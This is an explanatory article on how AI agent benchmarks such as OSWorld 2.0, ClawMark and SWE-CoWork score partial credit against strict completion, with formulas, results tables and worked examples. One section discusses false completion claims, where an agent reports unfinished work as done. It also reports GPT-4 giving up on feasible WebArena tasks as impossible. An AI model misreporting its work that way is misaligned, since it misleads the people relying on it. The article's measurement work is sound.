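# Partial Scores and Strict Completion in AI Agent Benchmarks, and the Hazard of Work That Looks Done

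## What do partial and strict scores measure?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for grading each attempt. Long tasks have many requirements, and an attempt often meets only some of them. A partial score gives credit for the share of requirements that an attempt meets. A strict completion rate is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every requirement.

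Many benchmarks now publish both partial and strict scores, and the two can differ widely. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 long computer tasks from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, the best agent earned a partial score of 54.8% and completed 20.6% of the tasks in the same runs. The meaning of both scores depends on how the benchmark defines its requirements and how it scores near misses.

### What a benchmark task contains

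Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, sets out the usual vocabulary. A task is one test with fixed inputs and criteria for success. A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt meets those criteria, usually through a list of separate checks (many papers say "checkpoints"). The transcript records everything the agent wrote and did. The outcome is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

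*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of *OSWorld 2.0*, has 369 desktop tasks. For each task, a configuration file restores a virtual machine to a saved state, copies in files and opens applications, so the agent starts in the middle of somebody's work. The agent receives a written instruction and a screenshot, and replies with a mouse or keyboard action. It gets a new screenshot after each action and continues until it signals that the task is finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. A script written for that task then fetches whatever the agent should have changed, such as a spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and compares it with the expected result.

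The script doesn't check how the agent did the task, because most computer tasks can be done in several valid ways. *OSWorld 2.0* takes the same approach to tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its graders run all of a task's checks, 27.25 on average, on the final state in no fixed order. Most of the checks are programs. Where a task calls for judgement, such as whether an email suits its context, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score. Programs and models both make grading errors, so the accuracy of both partial and strict scores depends on the accuracy of the checks.

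Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expense claim for a business trip. (*OSWorld 2.0* includes a far harder task of this kind, in which the agent must reconcile emails, bank records and an earlier report.) The invented version has ten checks in four groups:

- details: employee number, travel dates, cost centre, account code
- money: hotel bill, train fare, total
- evidence: train ticket, hotel receipt
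- submission: the claim has the status "submitted"

The agent gets everything right except that it attaches the receipt from a different hotel stay. It passes nine checks out of ten.

### The same run under different rules

Write $s_{ij}$ for the result of check $j$ on task $i$: 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, or something in between if the grader allows it. Write $w_{ij}$ for the weight of that check. Lai, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ClawForge*, a benchmark of command-line work, score a single run by the weighted share of its checks:

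$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The partial score $P$ of an agent is the average of $p_i$ over all $N$ tasks. The strict completion rate $C$ uses the same checks but gives nothing for anything short of a full pass:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{the run on task } i \text{ passes every required check}]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ stands for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and for 0 otherwise. If every check is required, a completed task adds the same amount to both averages. The strict rate then never exceeds the partial score, and the whole gap between them comes from runs that did not finish. The average partial score among those runs, the unfinished-run score $U$, follows from the two published numbers:

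$$P = C + (1 - C)\,U \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = \frac{P - C}{1 - C}$$

An agent that finishes 30 of 100 tasks and gets halfway, on average, through the other 70 has a partial score of 65%. More than half of that score comes from unfinished tasks.

Seven of the 18 benchmarks that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) assembled for *AgentTime*, a study of how agents manage their own running time, set no pass mark. Some benchmarks pass any run whose score reaches a threshold. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, sets its threshold at 0.75. How lenient a threshold is depends on the number of checks. With ten equal checks, a threshold of 0.95 allows no misses, so it is equivalent to the strict rule. With 27 it allows one miss, and with a hundred it allows five.

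Partial credit can be calculated in several ways. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, groups small evaluation steps into larger checkpoints and reports three partial scores alongside its strict success rate. The most demanding gives credit only for checkpoints in which every step is correct. A looser one takes the share of correct steps in each checkpoint and averages it across checkpoints. The loosest divides the number of correct steps by the total number of steps.

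The table applies these rules to the expense claim, treating its four groups as checkpoints. The last line gives the hotel receipt nine times the weight of any other check, assuming that a finance department cannot pay the claim without it.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict completion | one required check fails | 0 |
| Partial score, equal weights | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Share of groups with no error | 3/4 | 0.75 |
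| Average share within groups | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/4 | 0.875 |
| Pass at 0.95 or above | 0.90 is below 0.95 | fail |
| Pass at 0.75 or above | 0.90 is above 0.75 | pass |
| Partial score, receipt weighted 9 | 9/18 | 0.50 |

Equal weights assume that a wrong cost centre is exactly as bad as a wrong receipt. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild software from scratch, warns that a single failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw in a program, and that the share of tests passed is therefore useful only for comparing one model with another. Giving the receipt more weight lowers the faulty claim's score, but slowly. If the receipt has weight $w$ and the nine other checks each have weight 1, the claim scores $9/(9+w)$, so the receipt would need a weight of 81 to bring the score down to 0.10, and no finite weight would bring it to zero.

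Under a blocking rule, only failures on certain criteria prevent a pass. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 software engineering tasks, gives each criterion a severity. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every criterion marked "crux" or "critical", and failures on major, minor or extra-credit criteria never block a pass. If the receipt in the expense claim were marked critical, the run would fail. If the agent had instead got a minor detail wrong, the run would have passed with the same nine checks out of ten. Strict completion therefore depends only on the required checks. When some checks are optional, a completed task can have a partial score below 1, and the formula for $U$ no longer holds exactly. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of 480 tasks, avoids the distinction by including only must-have criteria, and gives this as its reason for ranking agents by strict completion.

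All of these rules grade one attempt at a time. Agents vary from run to run, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark, introduced a measure of consistency. It is written pass^k and gives the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of $k$ separate attempts. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate, averaged over tasks, is

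$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded. Suppose the agent files the same expense claim ten times, attaches the right receipt in eight of them, and makes no other errors. Then pass^3 is 56/120, or about 47%. But pass@3, the chance that at least one attempt in three succeeds, is 100%, because only two attempts failed and any group of three must include a success.

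Anthropic estimates the chance of repeated success by raising the success rate on one attempt to the power of the number of attempts, so an agent with a 75% success rate passes three times running with probability 0.75³, about 42%. This works for a single task or for tasks of equal difficulty, but the estimate is badly wrong for a benchmark of mixed difficulty. On the retail tasks of Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt and passed all eight attempts about 25% of the time, while 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. Its successes must have been concentrated on tasks that it got right almost every time, while it was unreliable on the rest.

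Consistency measures depend on the rule for passing a single attempt. *Claw-Eval* applies its threshold of 0.75 to pass^k as well. An agent that attached the same wrong receipt on every attempt would score 0.90 each time, so its measured reliability would be perfect under a threshold like this and zero under a strict rule. The choice of threshold also affects how models rank. When the benchmark's developers raised it to 0.80, the ranking hardly changed, with a Kendall correlation of 0.93 (identical rankings give 1). At 0.90, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.74.

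### From all-or-nothing grading to checkpoints

Scoring the same run both ways predates today's agents. *ALFRED* (2019), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, reported both "task success" and "goal-condition success". One task, putting a hot slice of potato on the counter, has four conditions. An agent that slices the potato and moves a slice to the counter without heating it meets two of them, so it scores 50% on goal-condition success and 0 on task success.

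The best-known early benchmarks for language-model agents gave no partial credit. *WebArena* (2023) set 812 tasks on replicas of working websites and reported only the share that an agent completed in full. Computer science students judged by the same rule completed 78% of a sample, and half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it undone, such as giving only a customer's name when the task asked for a name and an email address. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took 2,294 reported problems from open-source Python projects and counted a problem as resolved only if the model's patch applied to the code and every associated test then passed, including tests of features that already worked. Claude 2, the best model at the time, resolved about 2%. About 43% of its patches applied to the code, but those that then failed a test earned no credit.

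The first OSWorld also belongs with these two, though less clearly. Xie and colleagues defined a reward function that could return a fraction for a partly achieved goal, but *OSWorld 2.0* describes the original scoring as pass or fail. It lost little detail on tasks that took a person about two minutes. On a task of an hour or more, however, pass-or-fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that did nearly everything but skipped a last verification step. *OSWorld 2.0* adopted partial scores for that reason.

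Benchmarks began giving language-model agents partial credit in 2024. In January, *AgentBoard* (2024) introduced a "progress rate", by its own account the first fine-grained one for such agents. In December, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced 175 tasks set in a simulated software firm, where the agent browses internal websites, writes code and messages colleagues played by a language model. Each task has checkpoints that earn points. In a task that involves setting up a database server, the agent earns one point for downloading the code, three for building the program (the difficult part) and two for getting the server to respond.

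The formula that turns points into a score holds half of the credit back:

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

Here $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four points out of eight scores 0.25. The expense claim, with one point per check, would score 0.45, and attaching the right receipt would raise its score to 1. The last check to pass adds 0.55 to the score, and each earlier one adds 0.05.

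The best agent in the original paper, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24.0% of the tasks and scored 34.4% with partial credit. This result is two years old and the model has long been superseded, so it is not a measure of current ability, but it is still useful for learning to read scores. The scoring formula implies that the agent earned an average of 44.8% of the available points. A benchmark that reported that share directly would have shown a gap of about 21 percentage points between the partial score and the completion rate, instead of 10. On the tasks it did not complete, the agent earned about 27% of the points. Readers cannot compare partial scores from different benchmarks without knowing which formula produced each.

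Two benchmarks from May 2026, *OpenComputer* (2026) and *ClawForge*, report both a strict completion rate and a partial score, which is the share of checks passed with no credit withheld. The two measures can rank models differently. Of the seven models that Lai and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest strict rate but only the fifth-highest partial score. GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest partial score but the fourth-highest strict rate, so it passed a larger share of checks on the average task than Claude Opus 4.6 but completed fewer tasks.

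### What the agent says about its own work

A partial score measures how much of the work an agent did, and a strict completion rate measures how often it did all of it. Neither records whether the agent said it was done. In the expense example, the agent might end with "Your claim is complete." It might instead write that it submitted the claim but could not match the hotel receipt to the travel dates. Or it might run out of steps and write nothing. All three runs score 0.90 on partial credit and 0 on strict completion, but the employee learns where to look for the problem only in the second.

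A completion claim is a statement or signal from the agent that it has finished. If the work fails its checks, the claim is a false completion claim. In the original OSWorld, the agent ends a run with the action DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible, and the grading script then inspects the machine. Agents can also wrongly judge a task impossible. In *WebArena*, whose instructions told the agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that could be done.

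An agent's claim precision is the share of its completion claims that are true. Agents with the same strict completion rate can have different claim precision. For example, two agents might each finish 20 of 100 tasks. If the first reports success on all 100, its claim precision is 20%. If the second reports success only on the 20 it finished and reports a problem on the other 80, its claim precision is 100%.

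## How large is the gap in current benchmarks?

Five benchmarks published in 2026 report both partial scores and strict completion rates on long or multi-step work. Their leading agents earn between half and four-fifths of the available credit but finish from under 8% to about 45% of the tasks, a gap of roughly 30 to 60 percentage points. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the most detail, reporting both scores for nine configurations, along with costs and task lengths.

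### The June 2026 results

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, 69.6% of which take a skilled person more than an hour. The agent works on a desktop computer with ordinary programs and 31 websites that the developers host, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. In ten of the tasks, the situation can change while the agent works, for example when a new email arrives. In six, the agent should stop and ask a simulated user a question. The average task has 27.25 checks, all of them required. Before a task entered the benchmark, two people worked through it from start to finish and several agents attempted it, which helped the developers find faulty checks.

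The table shows the main results with a limit of 500 steps. Agents with batched actions can take several actions before they look at the screen again, while the others take one at a time. The unfinished-run score is calculated from the two published scores. Claude models come from Anthropic and GPT models from OpenAI.

| Agent | Actions | Partial score | Strict completion | Unfinished-run score | Cost per task |
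|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | batched | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | batched | 48.9% | 18.2% | 38% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | batched | 49.5% | 13.0% | 42% | $25.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | single | 49.3% | 18.5% | 38% | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | single | 49.1% | 13.9% | 41% | $35.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | single | 41.5% | 8.3% | 36% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | single | 22.3% | 4.6% | 19% | $2.40 |
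| Kimi 2.6 | single | 22.1% | 4.6% | 18% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | single | 21.5% | 2.8% | 19% | $3.80 |

The best agent finished about 22 tasks. On the other 86 or so, it earned 43% of the credit on average, though its scores varied widely. The developers examined the runs of four models more closely and found that 50.0% to 67.6% of runs, depending on the model, earned some credit without finishing. GPT-5.5 earned no credit on 19% of tasks, and MiniMax M3 earned none on 45%.

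The strongest of these agents complete 79–83% of the much shorter tasks in the original OSWorld, so they do not struggle with computers in general.

### What more computation buys

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that more inference, the computation an agent uses while it works, raises partial scores but not completion rates. Its data support a somewhat weaker claim.

GPT-5.5 earned its 49.5% partial score while writing only about 37,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 150,000 to earn 48.9%. Some agents also gained partial credit from a larger budget without finishing any more tasks. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists a cheaper run of the same model, at about $1,880 for the whole benchmark instead of $2,750, with a partial score of 46.7% and the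 same 13% completion rate. According to Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, moving Claude Sonnet 4.6 from medium to maximum thinking raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered its completion rate from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

Claude Opus 4.7's results don't fit the developers' conclusion well. Snorkel AI lists one run, which cost about $1,030, at 20.3% partial credit and 4.6% completion. The run in the table above used the same thinking level and single actions but cost about $3,870, and it reached 49.1% partial credit and 13.9% completion, triple the earlier completion rate. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't fit well either. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored 5.3 points higher on partial credit but 7.6 points higher on completion. This comparison can't settle whether the conclusion holds, because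 it mixes the effect of extra tokens with the effect of a different model.

Extra inference raises partial credit more readily than completion, and each further point of completion soon takes many more tokens. GPT-5.5 used a few thousand tokens per task for each point of its completion rate. From there to the best result on the benchmark, each further point took another 25,000 to 30,000 tokens per task.

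Completion rates also fall sharply as tasks get longer. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24%. On tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model exceeded 10%. On longer tasks, none of the models the developers plotted completed any, although partial scores stayed high. With 108 tasks divided by length, each group is small, so the downward trend is better established than the zero completion rate on the longest tasks. If the longest group held twenty tasks, an agent with a true completion rate of 10% would still have about a one in eight chance of completing none of them.

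### Four other benchmarks

*ClawMark* (2026) tests agents as office colleagues on 100 tasks that last between two and six simulated working days. In one, the agent handles an insurance claim for fire damage over six days. The simulated world changes between days, sometimes without notice. For example, a sensor log appears or somebody overwrites a table of rates. Programs then run 22 checks on the agent's work. The average task has 15.4 checks, and strict success requires passing all of them.

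The abstract of *ClawMark* reports a top score of 75.8 and a top completion rate of 20.0%, but these figures belong to different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 75.8% partial credit and completed 14.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 earned 74.6% and completed 20.0%. Sonnet's gap of almost 62 points is the largest among the leading models. Kimi K2.5 earned 56.0% partial credit and completed no tasks.

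*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as reproducing a figure from a research paper or repairing a robot's mapping software. Each run had a 90-minute limit. Grok 4.5, the strongest model, averaged a score of 0.51. It scored at least 0.95 on 13 tasks (28.3%) and earned a perfect score on nine (19.6%). Across all 17 models, the average pass rate was 6.4% when a pass required a score of at least 0.95 and 3.2% when it required a perfect score, so about half of the runs that passed at the lower threshold were not fully correct.

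Li and colleagues also published the distribution of scores, which few benchmarks do. Of 782 runs, 241 scored below 0.05, 50 reached 0.95, and 491 fell in between, including 90 that scored at least 0.75. These near misses were almost twice as common as passes, but runs that achieved practically nothing were far more common than either.

ClawForge-Bench, by Lai and colleagues, has 362 command-line tasks, which are shorter, with a limit of 25 steps. The agent manages calendars, emails and to-do lists that contain outdated or contradictory entries. In one task, a product release has the wrong next step, and the agent must remove it, create the right one and add a matching calendar event. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 45.3% of the tasks, the highest strict rate in this group of benchmarks, and had a partial score of 78.7%.

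The lowest completion rate comes from SWE-CoWork, a benchmark published by Xinping Lei and colleagues in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that it places agents in a simulated software company with 101 assignments, each with 26 simulated colleagues who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change does what it should, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements at the start, test scores rose by about 16 points but the completion rate did not change, much as extra steps had not changed GPT-5.5's completion rate. Faisal also describes Stripe Evals, in which coding agents build payment systems. The average score was 78.1%,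 and 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

| Benchmark | Task type | Tasks | Agent | Partial score | Strict score | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | desktop and web work | 108 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | every check |
| *ClawMark* | office work over several days | 100 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 20.0% | every check |
| *ClawMark* | office work over several days | 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.8% | 14.0% | every check |
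| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, Li and colleagues | technical work by typed command | 46 | Grok 4.5 | 51% | 19.6% | score of 1.0 |
| ClawForge-Bench, Lai and colleagues | short workflows with conflicting records | 362 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 45.3% | every required check |
| SWE-CoWork, Faisal | software development with colleagues | 101 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | about 63% | under 8% | whole assignment |

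### Why the gaps are not comparable

The gaps in such a table don't show how much of the work an agent finishes, so they are not evidence that agents are worse at finishing office work than desktop work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested on three of these benchmarks, and its gap was 32 points on ClawForge-Bench, 33 points on *OSWorld 2.0* and 62 points on *ClawMark*. The first two gaps are almost identical, yet the model completed 42.3% of the tasks on one benchmark and 8.3% on the other.

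The number of checks accounts for part of the difference. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would have a partial score of 95% however many checks each task had. It would complete 46% of tasks with 15 checks and 25% of tasks with 27.

Checks also differ in how hard they are to pass. Of the 1,537 checks in *ClawMark*, 55 test whether the agent has done something it must never do, such as approving the insurance claim before the fire department's report arrives. An agent that did nothing would presumably pass that check. Li and colleagues, by contrast, gave little weight to the simple checks that agents can see and most of the credit to hidden tests with harder inputs, such as renamed data fields and rotated images. Half credit on their benchmark probably represents more work than half credit on one with many easy checks.

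Weights also make the two scores differ. *ClawMark* gives its 55 prohibitions high weights, so breaking one lowers the partial score a lot but affects strict completion no more than any other failure does.

What counts as a perfect score depends on how a subtask is scored. Some of Li and colleagues' subtasks are scored as averages, such as the share of game levels an agent wins or the share of its predictions that are correct. An agent that wins 49 of 50 levels loses almost no partial credit but fails the strict rule. It would have passed a yes-or-no check for winning most of the levels.

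For these reasons, the size of a gap is most useful for comparing agents within one benchmark, where they faced the same checks under the same rules.

### Two scores, two rankings

As on ClawForge-Bench, the choice of score changes the ranking on *OSWorld 2.0*. With batched actions, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 on partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%, but trails on completion, 13.0% to 18.2%. GPT-5.5 costs less per attempt, but Opus 4.7 costs slightly less per finished task, at about $185 against $196.

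This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because a lead of 0.6 points is practically a tie and the difference in completion is five or six tasks out of 108. The wider pattern is more convincing. Four of the nine configurations have partial scores between 48.9% and 49.5%, but their completion rates range from 13.0% to 18.5%. Batching alone raised Opus 4.7's completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% but hardly changed its partial score, so someone who saw only the partial scores would have missed the improvement.

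On the ClawForge-Bench tasks in which the agent must fill in what is missing from a half-finished workflow, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a partial score of 88.1%, but GPT-5.2 completed 42.3% of the tasks and Opus 4.6 completed 78.8%. The partial score does not reflect this difference, which is large for anyone who needs finished work. GPT-5.2 may have left small omissions in many tasks, while Opus 4.6 failed fewer tasks but failed them more badly.

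Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two rankings across their 17 models. Part of the disagreement arises because strict scores stop distinguishing between weak agents. Ten of the 17 models never achieved a perfect score. Kimi K2.6 never reached even 0.95, though it came close on several tasks, with a best score of 0.94.

Newer models show the same kind of reversal. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests agents at 196 checkpoints across 36 programming problems and scores them under a strict rule and a looser "core" rule. GPT-5.6 Sol leads GPT-6 Astra by three checkpoints under the core rule, but Astra leads by four under the strict one. As with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the margins are too small to show which model is better, but large enough to decide which one ranks first on a leaderboard.

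Steel.dev ranks agents on *OSWorld 2.0* by partial score, which it says separates them better, and also lists completion rates where available. Epoch AI, a research group, charts the completion rate instead.

### Results since June

Agents have improved considerably on *OSWorld 2.0* since its first results. The next table lists later systems for which both scores are available. The results from Snorkel AI, Meta and Simular, which makes the agent Sai, come from Steel.dev. The Anthropic figures are the company's own, from the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 in September, as reproduced by the software company Vellum. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

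| System | Who ran it | Partial score | Strict completion | Gap in points | Unfinished-run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June) | benchmark developers | 54.8% | 20.6% | 34 | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% | 35 | 49% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | 35 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | 37 | 54% |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.25% | 45 | 62% |
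| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 72.9% | 36.1% | 37 | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 75.4% | 39.6% | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | 36 | 62% |

The rows do not come from identical tests. The developers issued a new version of the tasks in August, and Steel.dev notes that Anthropic modified both tasks and grading for its run of Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5's completion rate was 31.4% in Snorkel AI's run and 39.6% in Anthropic's, which shows how much such conditions matter. A cautious estimate is that completion has risen by about ten points since June, based on Snorkel AI's run of Opus 5 and Meta's run of Muse Spark 1.3. It would be unsafe to say that completion has doubled over that period.

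The gap has not narrowed. It was 34 points for the best agent in June and is between 35 and 45 in every later row. However, finished tasks now make up a larger share of the partial score, at 54% for Fable 5.1 compared with 38% for the best agent in June.

The gap has stayed the same size because agents leave fewer tasks unfinished but earn more partial credit on the ones they do leave. Opus 4.8's unfinished runs earned 43% of the credit on average, while the averages for the later systems in the table range from 49% to 62%. Unfinished work from a current agent is therefore more nearly complete than it was in June, and the person who receives it has fewer faults to go by in noticing that it is unfinished.

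Some of the best-known recent models have only a partial score. OpenAI announced 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the time per task down from about 75 minutes to 40. Steel.dev lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 69.2%, the best of three runs. Both companies used a subset of the tasks that works offline, and the site shows no completion rate for either model. The completion rate can't be worked out from the partial score, because models with almost the same partial score can complete different shares of the tasks. Sai scored 73.0% and completed 28.25% of the tasks, while Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% and completed 36.1%. In late November the site had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is not yet known whether the newest models have closed the gap.

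A partial score published alone is easy to misread. When Simular announced Sai's result, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) called it a 73% success rate and said the agent could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human intervention. Sai had fully completed 28.25% of them. A manager relying on the article would expect to step in on about one task in four but would have to do so on almost three in four.

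On other work the strict rate can be close to 100%. Signal65, a technology analyst firm, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on 280 jobs of its own design and gave credit only for fully completed jobs. The model completed 276, so partial credit for the other four could have raised its score by at most 1.4 points. The same model finished 41.7% of the tasks in Anthropic's run of *OSWorld 2.0*.

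## Why do high partial scores yield so few finished tasks?

An agent completes a task only if it passes every check, so even a low failure rate per check leads to a high failure rate per task. This arithmetic explains part of the gap between partial scores and completion rates, but agents complete far more tasks than it predicts because their failures are concentrated in some of the tasks. In those tasks, they usually leave much more than one item undone.

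### If failures were independent

Suppose an agent passes each check with probability $p$, and failing one check makes it no more likely to fail another. It then completes a task of $n$ checks with probability $p^n$. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* average about 27 checks. At that length, the agent would have to pass 97.5% of its checks to complete half of its tasks, and 99.6% to complete nine in ten.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation to explain the results on its 106 tasks in 23 business web applications. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 43.9% but completed only four tasks (3.8%). An agent that passed 95% of its checks would complete only 54% of tasks with 12 checks, and real agents pass far fewer than 95%. The paper therefore calls near-zero completion "a mathematical inevitability".

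This explanation predicts too few finished tasks. The table compares the predicted and actual completion rates on four sets of tasks. The last row comes from *FACET* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which generates command-line tasks for training agents.

| Tasks | Agent | Share of checks or credit | Checks per task | Completion if failures were independent | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
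| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 27.25 | below 0.0001% | 20.6% |
| *SaaS-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | typically 10–20 | 0.03% or less | 3.8% |
| *ClawMark* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 15.4 | 1.1% | 20.0% |
| *FACET* | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% | 22.77 | 7.8% | 20.9% |

If failures on *OSWorld 2.0* were independent, an agent would finish about one task in ten million, but the actual rate is one in five. This calculation assumes that every task has the average number of checks. Tasks with fewer checks are easier to finish, but that can't account for the difference. Even if every task had only three checks, an agent with an independent 54.8% chance of passing each one would finish only 16% of its tasks.

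Failures must therefore cluster. They do so partly because tasks differ in difficulty, so an agent passes everything on some and little on others. Checks within a task also depend on one another. In one *SaaS-Bench* task, the agent has to create a company customer called Arcturus Digital in an accounting program and then record invoices and a payment for it. Claude Opus 4.6 also entered the name of the company's contact person, Elena Vasquez, and the program created her as an individual customer instead. The agent then attached all the later records to her. The customer check was worth 1 point out of 33, but four later checks looked for records under the company's name, so this mistake lost the agent 10 points. Six of the nine models compared on this task failed to create the company customer, and none completed the task.

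The later failures in such a cascade lower the partial score but not the completion rate. Shi, Li and colleagues treat cascades as a cause of low completion, but the task had already failed when the agent created the wrong customer, before the other four checks failed. If the same five failures had been spread over five otherwise perfect tasks, all five tasks would have failed. So for a given partial score, an agent whose failures cascade finishes more tasks than one whose failures are scattered.

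### How much is missing from an unfinished run

On *OSWorld 2.0*, the strongest agents' unfinished runs earned only about 40% of the credit on average, far from a near miss. The *FACET* runs had almost the same completion rate as Opus 4.8, but their unfinished runs passed about 87% of the checks, typically failing about three out of 23. Some of that credit may not reflect any work, though. The method accepts a task if the checks as a whole fail before any work begins and pass after a reference solution has run, so individual checks can pass from the start, and an agent that did nothing would get credit for them.

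An average doesn't show how many runs were near misses. Opus 4.8's roughly 86 unfinished runs could each have scored 43%, or 39 of them could have scored 95% and the rest zero. Given the average, at most 41 could have scored 90% or above.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, unfinished runs that earned some credit averaged about 53% for GPT-5.5 and about 35% for MiniMax M3. Across the four models whose behaviour the developers studied, the median score among runs that earned any credit was 44%. So in most of these agents' failed runs, a good part of the work was missing or wrong.

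The developers also attached the label "final-state exactness failure" to between 84% and 95% of each model's runs. The label covers any plausible or partly complete result that misses a requirement, including one with missing files or the wrong items selected, so its frequency doesn't show that agents nearly always fail on some small detail. The label also hardly distinguishes one kind of failure from another, since GPT-5.5 failed 94 runs and 92 of its runs received the label.

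### Easy credit and decisive checks

On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents earn credit for steps whose inputs are in front of them, such as opening the right file, filling in a field from a receipt or saving the result in the right folder. They tend to lose credit when a value is hidden in another record, a requirement changes after they have read it, or the result has to be exact. They seldom fail because they can't click a button or write a script.

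In one task, a user who is afraid of spiders asks the agent to black out every spider in a 19-second game video and leave the rest alone. The agent kept the video's length and frame rate and covered most of the spiders with 14 timed black boxes. One box was on the wrong side of the picture, and others were so large that they hid parts of the background. The run earned 0.69, but a spider was still visible.

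Agents sometimes find the hidden information but fail the task because of other mistakes, as happened with the benchmark's expense claim. Over 493 steps, the agent read the account codes in a policy document, matched receipts to bank charges and took the employee number from an earlier claim. It then submitted a report with five expense lines and three attachments. The run scored 0.76 because the report had small errors in the location for the daily allowance and the attachments were missing a few images.

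On *SaaS-Bench*, every model examined passed a smaller share of the late checks than of the early ones. Most of the failed checks involved a missing record or file, and far fewer involved a wrong value. Shi, Li and colleagues conclude that agents often never reach or attempt the necessary step. This probably overstates how much work agents skip. In the Arcturus Digital task, for example, the grader reported the invoices as "not found" although they existed under Elena Vasquez's name.

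*OSWorld 2.0* concludes that agents score lowest on tasks that require them to recover or keep track of hidden information. Its raw scores don't show this. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 50.4% on tasks with unstated information and 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, compared with 44.0% on tasks that involve editing images, video or other media. GPT-5.5 completed 30% of the tasks in which new information arrives during the work, more than twice its overall rate, though there are only ten such tasks. The developers warn that raw scores can mislead, because an agent may fail a task for an unrelated reason or find a shortcut around the difficult part. They instead read individual runs to judge whether the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it. Those runs are good evidence of how hidden information makes agents fail, but weaker evidence that it does so more often than other difficulties.

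### How agents lose a requirement

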